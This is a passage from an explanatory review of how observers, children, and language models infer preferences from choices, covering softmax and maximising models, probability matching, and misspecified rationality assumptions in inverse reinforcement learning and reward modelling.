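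*Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier conference paper by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, reports that the softmax model was off by an average of 2.3 places for sweets. It describes the same number of students, the same cards and the same exclusions, so it appears to report the same data rather than a replication.

In a second experiment, 160 people online compared two choosers at a time. The hardest comparison came from a 1974 study by Darren Newtson. One person takes X with another sweet and passes up two bags of two sweets each. A second person takes X alone and passes up two single sweets. The first person passes up more sweets, which suggests they like X more, but they may have wanted the other sweet. Participants thought the second person liked X more, as softmax predicts. This shows that people can weigh cues against each other as Bayes' rule requires,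 but Jern and colleagues note that maximising makes similar predictions here.

### Pairs that error-free maximising calls equal

Jern and colleagues designed their third experiment to distinguish softmax from error-free maximising. Thirty online participants saw eight pairs of records and rated which person liked X more on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint meant that the evidence was equal. Error-free maximising implies that the two records in each pair are equally strong evidence, whereas softmax implies that one is stronger. The average rating was in the direction softmax predicts for all eight pairs, though for one pair the result was only just significant (p = 0.033, one-sided).

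This counts against error-free maximising, but an observer who assumes maximising with occasional slips would also judge one record to be stronger evidence than the other in many such pairs. The experiment varied how often the person chose, how many options they passed up, how many rival sweets X faced at a time, and how many sweets of the same kind were involved. The table gives an invented example of each and shows which record is stronger evidence for X.

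| Two records to compare | Softmax | Maximising with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| X over A once, or twice | twice | twice (361 to 1, against 19 to 1) |
| X over A, or X over A and a second, identical A | with the second A | with the second A (28 to 1, against 19 to 1) |
| X over A, B, C and D in one choice, or over each in turn | each in turn | each in turn (probability that X is best: 0.95, against 0.92) |
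| One X over one A, or four Xs over four As | four Xs | equal (19 to 1 both times) |

Only the last example separates the two rules. If X is worth 1 unit more than A, four Xs are worth 4 units more than four As, so a softmax chooser with β = 1 takes the better bag 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a gap of 1 unit. Under the error rule, the chooser takes the better bag equally often whatever the size of the gap. Participants' answers to pairs like this are therefore the experiment's main evidence for a graded rule over maximising with slips.

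But a simpler explanation for that evidence is that participants counted how many Xs each person took, which would lead them to favour the four Xs. Counting also gives the predicted answer in the first and third examples, but not in the second, where both people take one X. Only softmax explains all four kinds, although different participants may have used different methods.

The second example is a version of the red bus/blue bus problem. If participants treated duplicate sweets as extra evidence, they made the inference that critics object to in softmax. In that case, the feature that makes softmax a bad description of how people choose may make it a better description of how observers interpret choices.

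### Why the 2011 and 2017 results are compatible

The two papers' results seem to disagree but do not conflict, because the studies compared maximising with different rules. In the 2011 study's shape game, people appeared to assume maximising and not matching, which there meant the proportional rule. That study did not test softmax. In the third sweets experiment, people appeared not to assume maximising. As noted earlier, that experiment's heading uses "utility-matching" for softmax, and the experiment did not test the proportional rule.

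A single softmax rule could account for both sets of results if people expect choices to follow utility more closely in the game. On the third record, an observer using softmax ranks the cards as participants did after round ten if β is above about 0.8 per point in the first experiment, or 0.4 in the second. The threshold is lower in the second because a player who cares only about Box 2 loses 10 points by matching it, while in the first a player who sees only that box loses 5 points on average. At those values, the player makes this mistake less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas in the sweets model someone choosing between two random sweets takes the one she likes less about 17 per cent of the time.

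This difference is plausible, because hidden motives are more likely with sweets than in a points game. The students had also just played the game and knew how easy it was. But the 17 per cent comes from a β that Jern and colleagues fixed in advance, and no experiment has asked the same people about both situations.

### How much noise people expect in a moving agent

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum estimated β from people's judgments. They showed participants dots moving across a small grid towards one of three marked goals, and told them the dots were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, the animation paused at various points and 16 people rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw the paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien make several journeys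 and predicted its route from a new starting point.

People expected the aliens to move efficiently. In some mazes, the shorter way to goal B was through a gap in the wall. If an alien went round the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even when its latest steps were equally consistent with both.

Baker and colleagues compared four models of the observer, which all used softmax but differed in their assumptions about what the alien might be trying to do.

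| What the observer assumes about the alien | Judging during the journey | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | β = 0.5, correlation 0.82 | β = 0.5, correlation 0.57 | correlation −0.03 |
| It may change its goal | β = 2, correlation 0.97 | β = 0.5, correlation 0.95 | correlation 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way | β = 2.5, correlation 0.93 | β = 1, correlation 0.58 | β = 5, correlation 0.96 |
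| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | β = 2.5, correlation 0.96 | β = 2.5, correlation 0.91 | correlation 0.54 |

Suppose one action is better than another by the penalty for a single straight step. The alien takes the better action 1.6 times as often as the other when β = 0.5, about 7 times as often when β = 2, and about 150 times as often when β = 5.

The ratings in the first experiment imply that people expected either a very erratic alien or a fairly efficient one, depending on which goals the model allows. A model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only as noise, so it needs a low β. A model that lets the alien change its mind can also explain the detour as a change of goal, so β can be higher. Carbone and Hey likewise found that the fitted error rate in choices between gambles depended on the theory of preference. Researchers therefore cannot infer how much noise people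 expect without first knowing which goals those people consider possible.

The drop in β between the first two experiments raises another problem. For the model with changing goals, β fell from 2 to 0.5, although the aliens followed the same paths. Baker and colleagues offer two explanations. The new instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have made the aliens seem more erratic. Or judging an earlier moment may have been harder, so that participants were less sure of their answers. If the second explanation is right, the lower β partly describes the participants' own uncertainty. (The paper says that β fell for all the models, but the best-fitting values it reports are lower for only two of the four.)

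Baker and colleagues attribute the high β in the third experiment to less erratic paths. Their explanation fits the idea that observers adjust their expectations to the chooser's competence, but the result is weak evidence for that idea because the participants were different people doing a different task, and any β from 2 upwards fitted their predictions well.

### Young children as observers

Preschool children also seem to treat consistent choices as a sign of a strong preference. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, applied a softmax model to several experiments with children. In one, a squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box of toys, and children aged three and four then chose which of three toys the squirrel liked. Over two rounds with different toys, they chose the type the squirrel had taken an average of 0.96 times when the box held only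 that type, 1.29 times when that type made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18 per cent.

The softmax model fits this pattern, but other rules would too. A squirrel with no preference would take five red discs in a row about once in 32 attempts from the half-and-half box, and about once in 5,300 from the box with few red discs. An observer who thinks the squirrel might be indifferent should therefore learn more from the second box, even if the observer assumes that squirrels maximise without error.

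Another experiment better distinguishes the rules. Thirty-one children watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet never chose between A and B, 86 per cent of the children thought it would prefer A. When each toy was compared with a new one, 82 per cent expected the puppet to prefer A to the new toy, 57 per cent expected it to prefer B, and 36 per cent expected it to prefer C.

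Maximising with a fixed ε of 0.1 cannot explain the 86 per cent. Under that rule, the record implies only that A and B are both better than C, so the children should have been almost evenly split. Error-free maximising can explain it, because a puppet that sometimes takes B and sometimes C must value them equally, which puts A above both. But B and C should then do equally well against a new toy, and the children favoured B. Softmax explains both results because it treats seven choices out of ten as a mild preference. With 31 children, the difference between 57 and 36 per cent is only suggestive.

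Lucas and colleagues also tested a model based on *elimination by aspects*, in which the chooser picks one feature at a time and discards every option that lacks it. A simple version failed to reproduce several of the main results, and a more complex one still fitted worse than softmax.

Children may also assume options that the experimenter did not intend. When the box contained only red discs, the squirrel's choices gave the model no evidence of a preference, but the children still leaned slightly towards the disc, though not to a statistically significant degree. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the squirrel could have declined to take anything, and the model fitted better once it included an unseen alternative. Observers' conclusions depend on what they think the chooser could have done, but researchers seldom ask them about this in experiments of this kind.

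### Noise in the chooser and noise in the ratings

An observer can give uncertain ratings because she expects the chooser to make mistakes, or because her own ratings are careless. Suppose every participant in the shape game assumed that the chooser maximised without error, but one rating in five was careless and favoured no card on average. After the odd round, the average rating for "neither box" would be 0.8 + 0.2/3, or 0.87. Careful observers who assumed ε = 0.01 would give almost the same rating, 0.86.

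The next two rounds distinguish the explanations. The average would stay at 0.87 if the ratings were careless, but would fall to 0.80 and then 0.73 if observers assumed ε = 0.01. Participants' average did fall, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain their doubts. This check is impossible with only one judgment per record or only an overall correlation.

A correlation also doesn't show how many people or how much independent evidence it is based on. The 0.95 for maximising is calculated from 90 averages (three cards, ten rounds and three records), all from the same 15 students. The averages aren't independent, because the ratings for the three cards add up to 1 in every round and consecutive rounds share nearly all their evidence. A correlation also doesn't measure whether people are as confident as the model. If their ratings moved away from one third in the same direction as the model's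 predictions but only half as far, the correlation would still be perfect.

People's ratings may also reflect a taste for simple explanations. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni asked participants to rate or produce explanations of somebody's behaviour. Participants judged explanations about what the person liked by how simple they were and how rational they made the behaviour. For explanations about what the person knew, only rationality seemed to matter. An observer who prefers a simple explanation of somebody's tastes has to leave some choices unexplained, and a researcher who ignores that preference could mistake it for an expectation that people choose erratically.

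Asking people to predict choices would be more direct. If participants know what each option is worth to the chooser, the probabilities they give to the options show which decision function they assume. Jern and Kemp (2015) studied prediction in the first of four experiments in *A decision network account of reasoning about other people's choices*, and inferences about goals and knowledge in the other three. Their model, which assumes that people choose in order to achieve goals, explained the results better than the alternatives.

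Even in a prediction task, the form of the question can affect what participants seem to assume. If they must name a single option each time, someone who believes the player will take the best shape 80 per cent of the time may name it every time or in only 80 per cent of her answers. She would seem to assume maximising in the first case but not in the second, although her belief is the same. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for probabilities, and they can measure carelessness by asking each person about the same record twice.

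## Whether real choosers behave as observers assume

To test observers' assumptions about how people choose, researchers need tasks where they already know what the chooser wants, so they usually pay participants for correct answers.

One of the oldest such tasks is a guessing game. On each trial either a green or a red light comes on, and the player earns a small sum for predicting which. If green comes on at random 70 per cent of the time, a player who wants the money should guess green every time, but many people guess green on about 70 per cent of trials. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) traces it to experiments from the 1950s.

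A matcher is right when she says green and green comes on, or says red and red comes on:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

So she is right 58 per cent of the time, and a maximiser 70 per cent. If the more common colour has probability p, matching lowers the share of correct guesses by (1 − p)(2p − 1). The reduction is 0.12 here and never more than 0.125, so matching is a fairly small mistake.

Writers often cite probability matching as evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, warns that these writers disagree about what the term means and whether the data are valid.

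### Probability matching is not utility-matching

A probability matcher guesses each colour as often as it occurs, whatever the prizes. A utility-matching player chooses each option in proportion to its expected utility. The two rules agree when both colours pay the same and a wrong guess pays nothing, but they differ under other payments. The table shows how often each player says green if utility is proportional to money.

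| Payment | Probability matching | Utility-matching | Maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for a correct guess of either colour | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| $1 for a correct green, $3 for a correct red | 70% | 44% | 0% |
| $1 for every guess, and $1 more if it is correct | 70% | 57% | 100% |

Experiments with equal prizes can't show whether people are matching probabilities or utilities. When someone chooses between a guaranteed $10 and a guaranteed $20, probability matching makes no prediction.

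A 2011 experiment by Koehler and James counts against utility-matching even when prizes are equal. One group made ten predictions for the same game, in which one outcome was always 70 per cent likely. The other group made one prediction for each of ten different games, such as spinning a wheel or rolling a die, with the same odds. In the repeated game, 38 per cent of people matched the odds exactly and 44 per cent always chose the likelier outcome. With ten different games, those figures were 3 and 70 per cent. The expected utilities were the same in both groups, so utility-matching and the softmax rule with a fixed β both predict no difference.

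Koehler and James think matchers plan the series as a whole, predicting seven greens in ten because they expect about seven. The results support this. About two thirds of the people who did not maximise in the repeated game predicted exactly seven greens, whereas someone who independently said green with probability 0.7 each time would do so in only 27 per cent of series.

### Payment, feedback and practice

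Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, gave people large payments, regular feedback and long training, and found that all three moved them towards maximising. The effect of payment fits softmax better than utility-matching, because larger payments make errors less frequent under softmax but don't change choices under utility-matching.

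After every 50 trials, players saw how often they had been right and how often the best strategy would have been right. Shanks and colleagues counted players as maximisers if they chose the more likely outcome at least 50 times in a row. Six of 16 players did so in an experiment with 300 trials, and eight of 12 did in another with 1,800. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance.

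Shanks and colleagues take their results as support for rational choice theory. Koehler and James find it striking that a third of players never settled on such a simple strategy in 1,800 trials, despite repeated hints that they could do better. An observer who assumes maximising may therefore be right about a practised player but badly wrong about a beginner.

Matching may not always be a mistake from the player's point of view. If she suspects a pattern in the lights, she has a reason to vary her guesses, because finding the pattern would let her beat 70 per cent. She would then be choosing sensibly on a false belief. In studies that Koehler and James review, people who less often chose the likelier option reported more complicated rules. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found that people who thought they had spotted a pattern randomised more. People who had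 taken classes in probability and statistics also randomised more, which counts against the view that matching is simple ignorance.

But people also match when they know the odds and have no sequence to learn from. Rubinstein (2002) told two classes of undergraduates to guess the colours of five cards drawn from a pack in which green was the most common colour. In one class 42 per cent gave the best answer, green all five times, and in the other 38 per cent did. About 30 per cent guessed colours in proportion to the pack. The prizes were imaginary, but Koehler and James also found matching when the prizes were real dollar coins hidden under coloured cups. Over 40 per cent of the people who matched in that task later picked maximising as the better strategy when they saw the two side by side, so these people seem to have matched because they overlooked maximising.

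People also differ from one another in consistent ways. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked people to make the same choice twenty times at once, both in games and in individual decisions. A sizeable fraction mixed their answers in every kind of task, even when one option was clearly better. An average of 85 per cent correct choices could therefore come from a group in which half the people maximise and half match. An error rate fitted to that average would not describe either half.

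### What language models expect of people

Programs that assist people also need to predict how people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on choices13k, a set of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people each made five choices on every problem. The study used the 9,831 problems that showed the probabilities and gave feedback.

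The researchers asked each model which gamble a person would choose. They compared its predictions with people's actual choices and with the gamble that had the higher expected value (average payout). The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Whose answers | Correlation with higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
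| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

Liu and colleagues also report squared errors, which imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97 per cent of problems. Most people chose that gamble in only about 74 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning contributed a lot to GPT-4o's tendency to predict the higher-value gamble. When GPT-4o answered directly, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with expected value and 0.48 with people's choices.

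The 74 per cent is also a problem for softmax if utility is just money. A softmax chooser takes the better option more often than not, so most people should choose the higher-value gamble in nearly every problem, apart from close calls. People's departures from expected value tend to be systematic. In Kahneman and Tversky's account, people take risks for a small chance of a gain but avoid them when a gain is likely, and they do the reverse with losses.

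Not all of these departures are mistakes. Someone who prefers $5 for certain to an even chance of $11 gives up 50 cents of expected value, but she may just dislike risk. The payment rule can also make the option with the lower expected value the better choice. According to the prompt, participants received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus, and a loss reduced the bonus only to zero. A certain loss of $5 has a higher expected value than an even chance of winning $10 or losing $30, but only the gamble can earn a bonus, so a person who wanted money would take it.

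The prompt also told the models that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages them to predict maximising, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o predict a monkey's choices instead, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.87, and the correlation with people's choices rose to 0.63. When it predicted the choices of men and women of various ages, the correlation with people's choices was between 0.53 and 0.55. The result also doesn't depend on forcing the model to name one gamble. When GPT-4o estimated the share of people who would choose each gamble, its predictions still correlated at 0.85 with expected value and 0.58 with people's choices.

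In a separate test, the models ranked the 47 recorded choices of sweets or shocks that Jern and colleagues had shown to students. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the students' at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models, like people, expect others to choose rationally, even though people don't actually choose that way.

The high correlations are good evidence that GPT-4o draws much the same inferences from such choices as people do. They are weaker evidence about the assumptions behind those inferences, because maximising, softmax and matching all produce nearly the same ranking for sweets. Also, the evidence about people's expectations comes from sweets and shocks, while the evidence about their behaviour comes from gambles. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices between the gambles, so people might have made better predictions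 than the models did.

### Newer models and strategic games

All five of those models are now several generations old. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, across model families, models that reason before answering are consistently more rational than those that don't, and maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. But this finding concerns the models' own choices, and a model that maximises expected gains could still correctly predict that people won't.

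A more direct test comes from games in which players have to predict each other. In "guess the number", everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average (or two thirds, in some versions) wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50, so 25 is a good choice. If the others have worked that out, 12 or 13 is better, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. A player who overestimates how far her opponents reason picks too low and loses.

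Economists at Moscow's Higher School of Economics and a colleague in Lausanne had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, replay 16 classic experiments with this game. According to a report by the Bosnian news outlet Avaz, *ChatGPT i Claude pokazuju ograničenja u razumijevanju ljudske racionalnosti*, the models often overestimated how rational their human opponents were. They adjusted to the opponents described in the prompt, choosing numbers near 0 against game theorists and much higher ones against first-year students. But they failed to identify the dominant strategy in the two-player game, which is to choose 0 because the lower number always wins.

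People sometimes adjust to their opponents too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) cites an experiment in which people picked lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. But in *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found that people used almost the same strategies against language models as against one another. The more than 200 participants played Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. They still beat the models, whose strategies were simpler and more stereotyped.

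### People who make the same mistake every day

Softmax also treats the noise in each choice as independent, but people often repeat their mistakes. This would be a weakness in softmax as a description of people even if it got the frequency of mistakes right.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but she takes A four days in a row. If the observer already knows that she wants to arrive quickly, softmax makes the same prediction for day five as for day one, that she will probably take B, whereas most people would predict A.

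Their alternative applies the exponential formula to *policies*. A policy is a complete rule for behaviour, which gives the probability of each action in every situation. The *Boltzmann policy distribution* is

P(policy) ∝ base weight × exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The base weight is the weight a policy has before the observer considers rewards. It is controlled by a setting called α, and a low α gives more weight to policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. The observer starts with this distribution over policies and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts. Good policies are the most probable at first, but if the person keeps doing something slightly worse, the observer's predictions soon shift.

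This can happen quickly. Suppose there are only two routes, and the observer at first gives the slower one a probability of 20 per cent.

| Probability of the slower route tomorrow | At first | After taking it once | After taking it four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Policy distribution, α = 0.2 | 20% | 70% | 93% |
| Policy distribution, α = 1 | 20% | 38% | 69% |

A realistic task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained two neural networks, neither on human data. The first turns a string of random numbers into a policy, and they rewarded it for policies that score well and differ from one another. They trained the second on thousands of examples of play generated from these policies, to predict a player's next action from her earlier ones.

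They tested the method on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, neither softmax nor a program trained to play optimally predicted the players' actions any better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to imitate recordings of other people playing the same game. The policy distribution had only the current game to learn from, which lasted about three minutes.

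Softmax did so badly partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player does nothing. A model can score well just by predicting "stay" often. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions, softmax improved but still did worse than the policy distribution and behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning was slightly more accurate than the policy distribution on the remaining actions.

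A computer partner trained with the policy distribution also worked better than one trained with softmax, although its teammate was an imitation of a human player. Giving the partner a memory of its teammate's earlier actions made little difference. This is surprising, since learning from earlier actions is the method's main advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that such partners may be hard to train.

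The policy distribution captures a person's consistent errors but not their causes. It would treat a commuter who doesn't know about route B the same as one who walks route A out of habit, at least until one of them sees a map and their choices could differ. It also assumes that people are usually close to optimal, so it may do badly when someone is far from optimal.

### Expectations or behaviour

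An observer who wants to infer what a person values should model how people actually choose, because the likelihood in Bayes' rule depends on how the person chooses, whatever others expect of her. If a player says red three times in ten because she is matching her guesses to how often red comes up, an observer who expects near-optimal play might conclude that she likes saying red.

People's expectations matter when the aim is to predict how they will interpret an action. A robot reaching for a cup should move in a way that bystanders understand, so it needs a model of what they expect, even if they are wrong about how people choose. Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to match human expectations and another to simulate human behaviour.

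There is still a case for using expectations to infer values. Researchers can identify mistakes in the light game or in Overcooked because they know the score the player is trying to achieve. When someone chooses a job or declines a trip to a museum, nobody has such a score to check against. Human observers have long experience of choices like these, so an observer without better data could reasonably start from their judgement.

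The other option is to measure how people err in paid tasks and assume they err the same way elsewhere. The experiment with ten different games is a reason for caution, because a superficial change to the task cut exact matching from 38 per cent to 3 per cent.

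## How a wrong assumption distorts the inferred values

An observer who assumes the wrong decision function may still infer the right preferences. Suppose someone values tea 1 unit more than coffee and follows the softmax rule with β = 1, so she chooses tea 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes β = 5 expects her choices to be much more consistent, so he infers a difference of only ln(0.73/0.27) ÷ 5, or 0.2 units. He underestimates all the differences in her utilities by the same factor of five, so he still ranks her drinks correctly and would also choose correctly for her between gambles.

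Underestimating the scale of a guest's utilities matters only when the observer compares them with something measured separately. Suppose the observer is the host, and making tea takes effort worth 0.5 units. If the host thinks the guest would gain 0.2 from having tea instead of coffee, the host will serve coffee, although the guest would actually gain 1.

### Which errors leave the order intact

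Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless in this way when choices form a sequence. They first ask when two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order. They prove that this happens only when some combination of three changes turns one function into the other:

- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
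- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward;
- *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where γ is the discount rate and Φ is any number attached to each state.

Potential shaping adds a reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. This adds the same total to every route from a given starting point, so it doesn't favour any of them.

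The same paper proves that an observer who assumes the wrong decision function still gets the order right exactly when the chooser behaves as the assumed kind of chooser would with a reward function altered in one of these ways. This presupposes that the observer would get the order right if the assumption were true. A wrong β meets this condition, because it changes only the scale of the inferred utilities.

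Assuming a constant error parameter β can distort the inferred values when the true β varies between situations. Suppose a woman is alert at breakfast (β = 2) and tired at dinner (β = 0.25). The better breakfast is worth 1 unit more to her than the alternative, and the better dinner 4 units more. She takes the better option 88 per cent of the time at breakfast and 73 per cent at dinner. An observer who assumes β = 1 at both meals infers differences of 2 units and 1 unit. He gets her preference at each meal right, but if he can provide the better option at only one meal, he will choose breakfast, although the better dinner would benefit her more.

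Skalse and Abate also consider a looser standard, which requires only that the inferred reward function make the same policies optimal as the true one. With enough data, a softmax observer meets this standard if the action the chooser takes most often in each situation is the best one for her. The observer doesn't meet even this standard when the chooser is the smoker who wants to quit but usually gives in.

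### When a prior fixes the scale

The tea example works because the observer can shrink the utilities, but a prior can prevent this. Suppose an observer knows that a woman either values peaches 2 units more than apples or has no preference, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. She does prefer peaches, and her β is 0.5, so in 100 choices she takes a peach 73 times. The table shows what the observer concludes.

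| Assumed β | Odds that she prefers peaches |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 4,500 to 1 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 59,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 to 15 million |
| 5 | less than 1 to 10⁸⁷ |

Halving β leaves the observer right and still very confident, but tripling it to 1.5 makes him almost certain of the wrong answer. He then expects someone who prefers peaches to take an apple only 5 per cent of the time, so he concludes from the 27 apples that the person is indifferent.

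Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain this asymmetry. If a chooser takes an option worth d less to her than the best one, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−βd) under her true utilities. Each mistake therefore counts exponentially more against her true utilities as the assumed β rises. A low assumed β leaves the observer unsure of her utilities, because any choice might be a mistake.

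Ghosal and colleagues also claim that underestimating β does no harm when the chooser never errs, because her true utilities remain a best fit at any β. Their proof does not establish this, because it never compares the true utilities with other candidates. Suppose a diner always orders dish A, which is worth 10 to her, while B and C are worth 9 each. A rival candidate says that A is worth 9 to her, B 10 and C nothing. At β = 0.1, her true utilities give A a probability of 0.356 and the rival gives it 0.398, because a worthless C takes less probability from A. After 50 dinners, the observer favours the rival by about 270 to 1 and would order her dish B. At β = 0.5, her true utilities fit better than the rival, so a low β is safer only within limits.

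Ghosal and colleagues simulated choosers moving across coloured grids, and an observer weighed 1,000 candidate reward functions to infer what they valued. An observer who assumed β = 1 did badly when the choosers were much noisier than that, but lost little when they were more reliable.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program approximates the posterior over reward functions with a neural network, which lets it handle problems as large as Atari games. In an appendix, they tested every pairing of true and assumed β from four values, ranging from random behaviour to optimal play on a grid. They ran the test 30 times, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the program did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating β appeared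 to be better than overestimating it. However, they measured how much probability the program gave to the best action, not how accurately it recovered the rewards, and the demonstrators were simulated softmax choosers.

### Pooling choices of unequal reliability

Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually assume a single β for all raters. This is fairly harmless if every rater judges the same pairs of answers and wants the same things. Careless raters bring each vote closer to 50–50, but the better answer still gets the majority, and larger differences between answers still produce larger majorities.

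A wrong β can change the order of the inferred values when different raters judge different pairs, as could happen if a developer hires a new team to compare a new batch of answers. Suppose three answers to the same prompt have true values of 0 for C, 1 for A and 2 for B. Careful raters (β = 2) compare A with C and prefer A 88 per cent of the time. Careless raters (β = 0.5) compare B with C and prefer B 73 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted with β = 1 for everyone gives A a value of 2 and B a value of 1. Training on its scores would make the language model more likely to give A, the worse answer, and more comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce the error. Using the correct β for each team would recover the true values.

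The same problem arises when an observer combines several kinds of feedback. Someone may find it easy to say which of two robot movements is better but hard to steer the robot herself. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people whose β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stopping the robot and 0.1 for demonstrations. The observer chose which kind of feedback to request next. When it assumed β = 1 for all three, it often chose the wrong kind because it underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons. In a second simulation, where β = 1 was too high for every kind of feedback, misreading the answers harmed the observer's inferences more than requesting the wrong kind did.

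Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were not always the most informative feedback, although it is common to begin with them and refine the result with comparisons. This was true even when β was set to the same value for every kind of feedback. A demonstrator picks from a huge range of possible movements, and if she is erratic, the observer learns little from most of what she does. A comparison has only two options, so the observer can choose a pair that distinguishes between the remaining candidate values.

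Seven people also gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. Estimating β separately for demonstrations and comparisons gave better results than assuming β = 1 for both, especially when the observer could choose which type of feedback to ask for. For comparisons alone it made little difference, because people answered them almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

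### When mistakes have a direction

Systematic mistakes don't average out, so changing the error parameter β cannot repair an inference drawn from them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared the harm from the mistakes themselves with the harm from misunderstanding them. It used simulated choosers because nobody knows a real person's true reward function.

Chan and colleagues created 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate sets of rewards. The choosers either planned perfectly or had one of eight flaws, each tested at several strengths, including softmax noise, short-sightedness, optimism and a false idea of how much control they had. An observer saw up to 30 actions and applied Bayes' rule exactly to infer the rewards. The observer was scored by *log loss*,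 the average of −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the true rewards. Lower is better, and an observer who keeps an even prior over the 64 candidates scores 4.16.

When the observer knew the chooser's flaw, many flaws made the inference worse. But seven of the eight flaws, at one or more levels of severity, made it better than inference from a perfect planner. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

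Flawed choosers can reveal more than perfect ones because their behaviour varies more with what they want. Softmax errors, for example, show how strong a preference is, whereas error-free choices show only its direction. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations perfect choices reveal nothing about the reward while softmax choices identify it completely. Other flaws, such as optimism, can help for a similar reason. In a grid with a dangerous hole, a perfect planner in certain squares moved away from the hole whichever of two rewards was larger. An optimistic planner took the risk and headed for the larger reward, so an observer could tell which one it was.

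The same effect appeared in a driving simulator, where a driver had one of four sets of preferences and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. Giving each set equal probability results in a score of 1.39.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (second method; 1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing about them. The short-sighted drivers also merged unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, though this would be harder to justify on real roads than in a simulator.

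These benefits disappear if the observer assumes the wrong flaw. When the observer assumed softmax with β = 10 instead of the true flaw, its performance fell by much more than it had varied between the best and worst flaws. In some cases it did worse than if it had kept its prior, because a wrong assumption can make an observer confident in the wrong answer. With two candidates, an observer that gives the truth a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69, while one whose wrong assumption leads it to give the truth a probability of 0.001 has a log loss of 6.9.

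In one of their grids, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the other one is too far away for her to consider. A softmax observer wrongly assumes she compared the two, and so infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

A roughly correct model of the chooser's flaw often prevented the worst results. In many cases, an observer that knew the kind of flaw but not its strength did better than one that assumed softmax. An observer also did better than the softmax one if it confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead and giving too little weight to later rewards. But each simulated chooser had a single flaw from a short list, while a real person may have several at once, including some that no researcher has described.

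Ghosal and colleagues found that adjusting β to the chooser improved inference when the chooser was short-sighted or attended only to the most intense moment, but not when the chooser was optimistic. Even where it helped, an observer who knew the true flaw often did much better. When the chooser was extremely short-sighted, softmax described the behaviour closely, but the observer still failed to identify the reward function because most candidates fitted about equally well.

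### How much damage a small error can do

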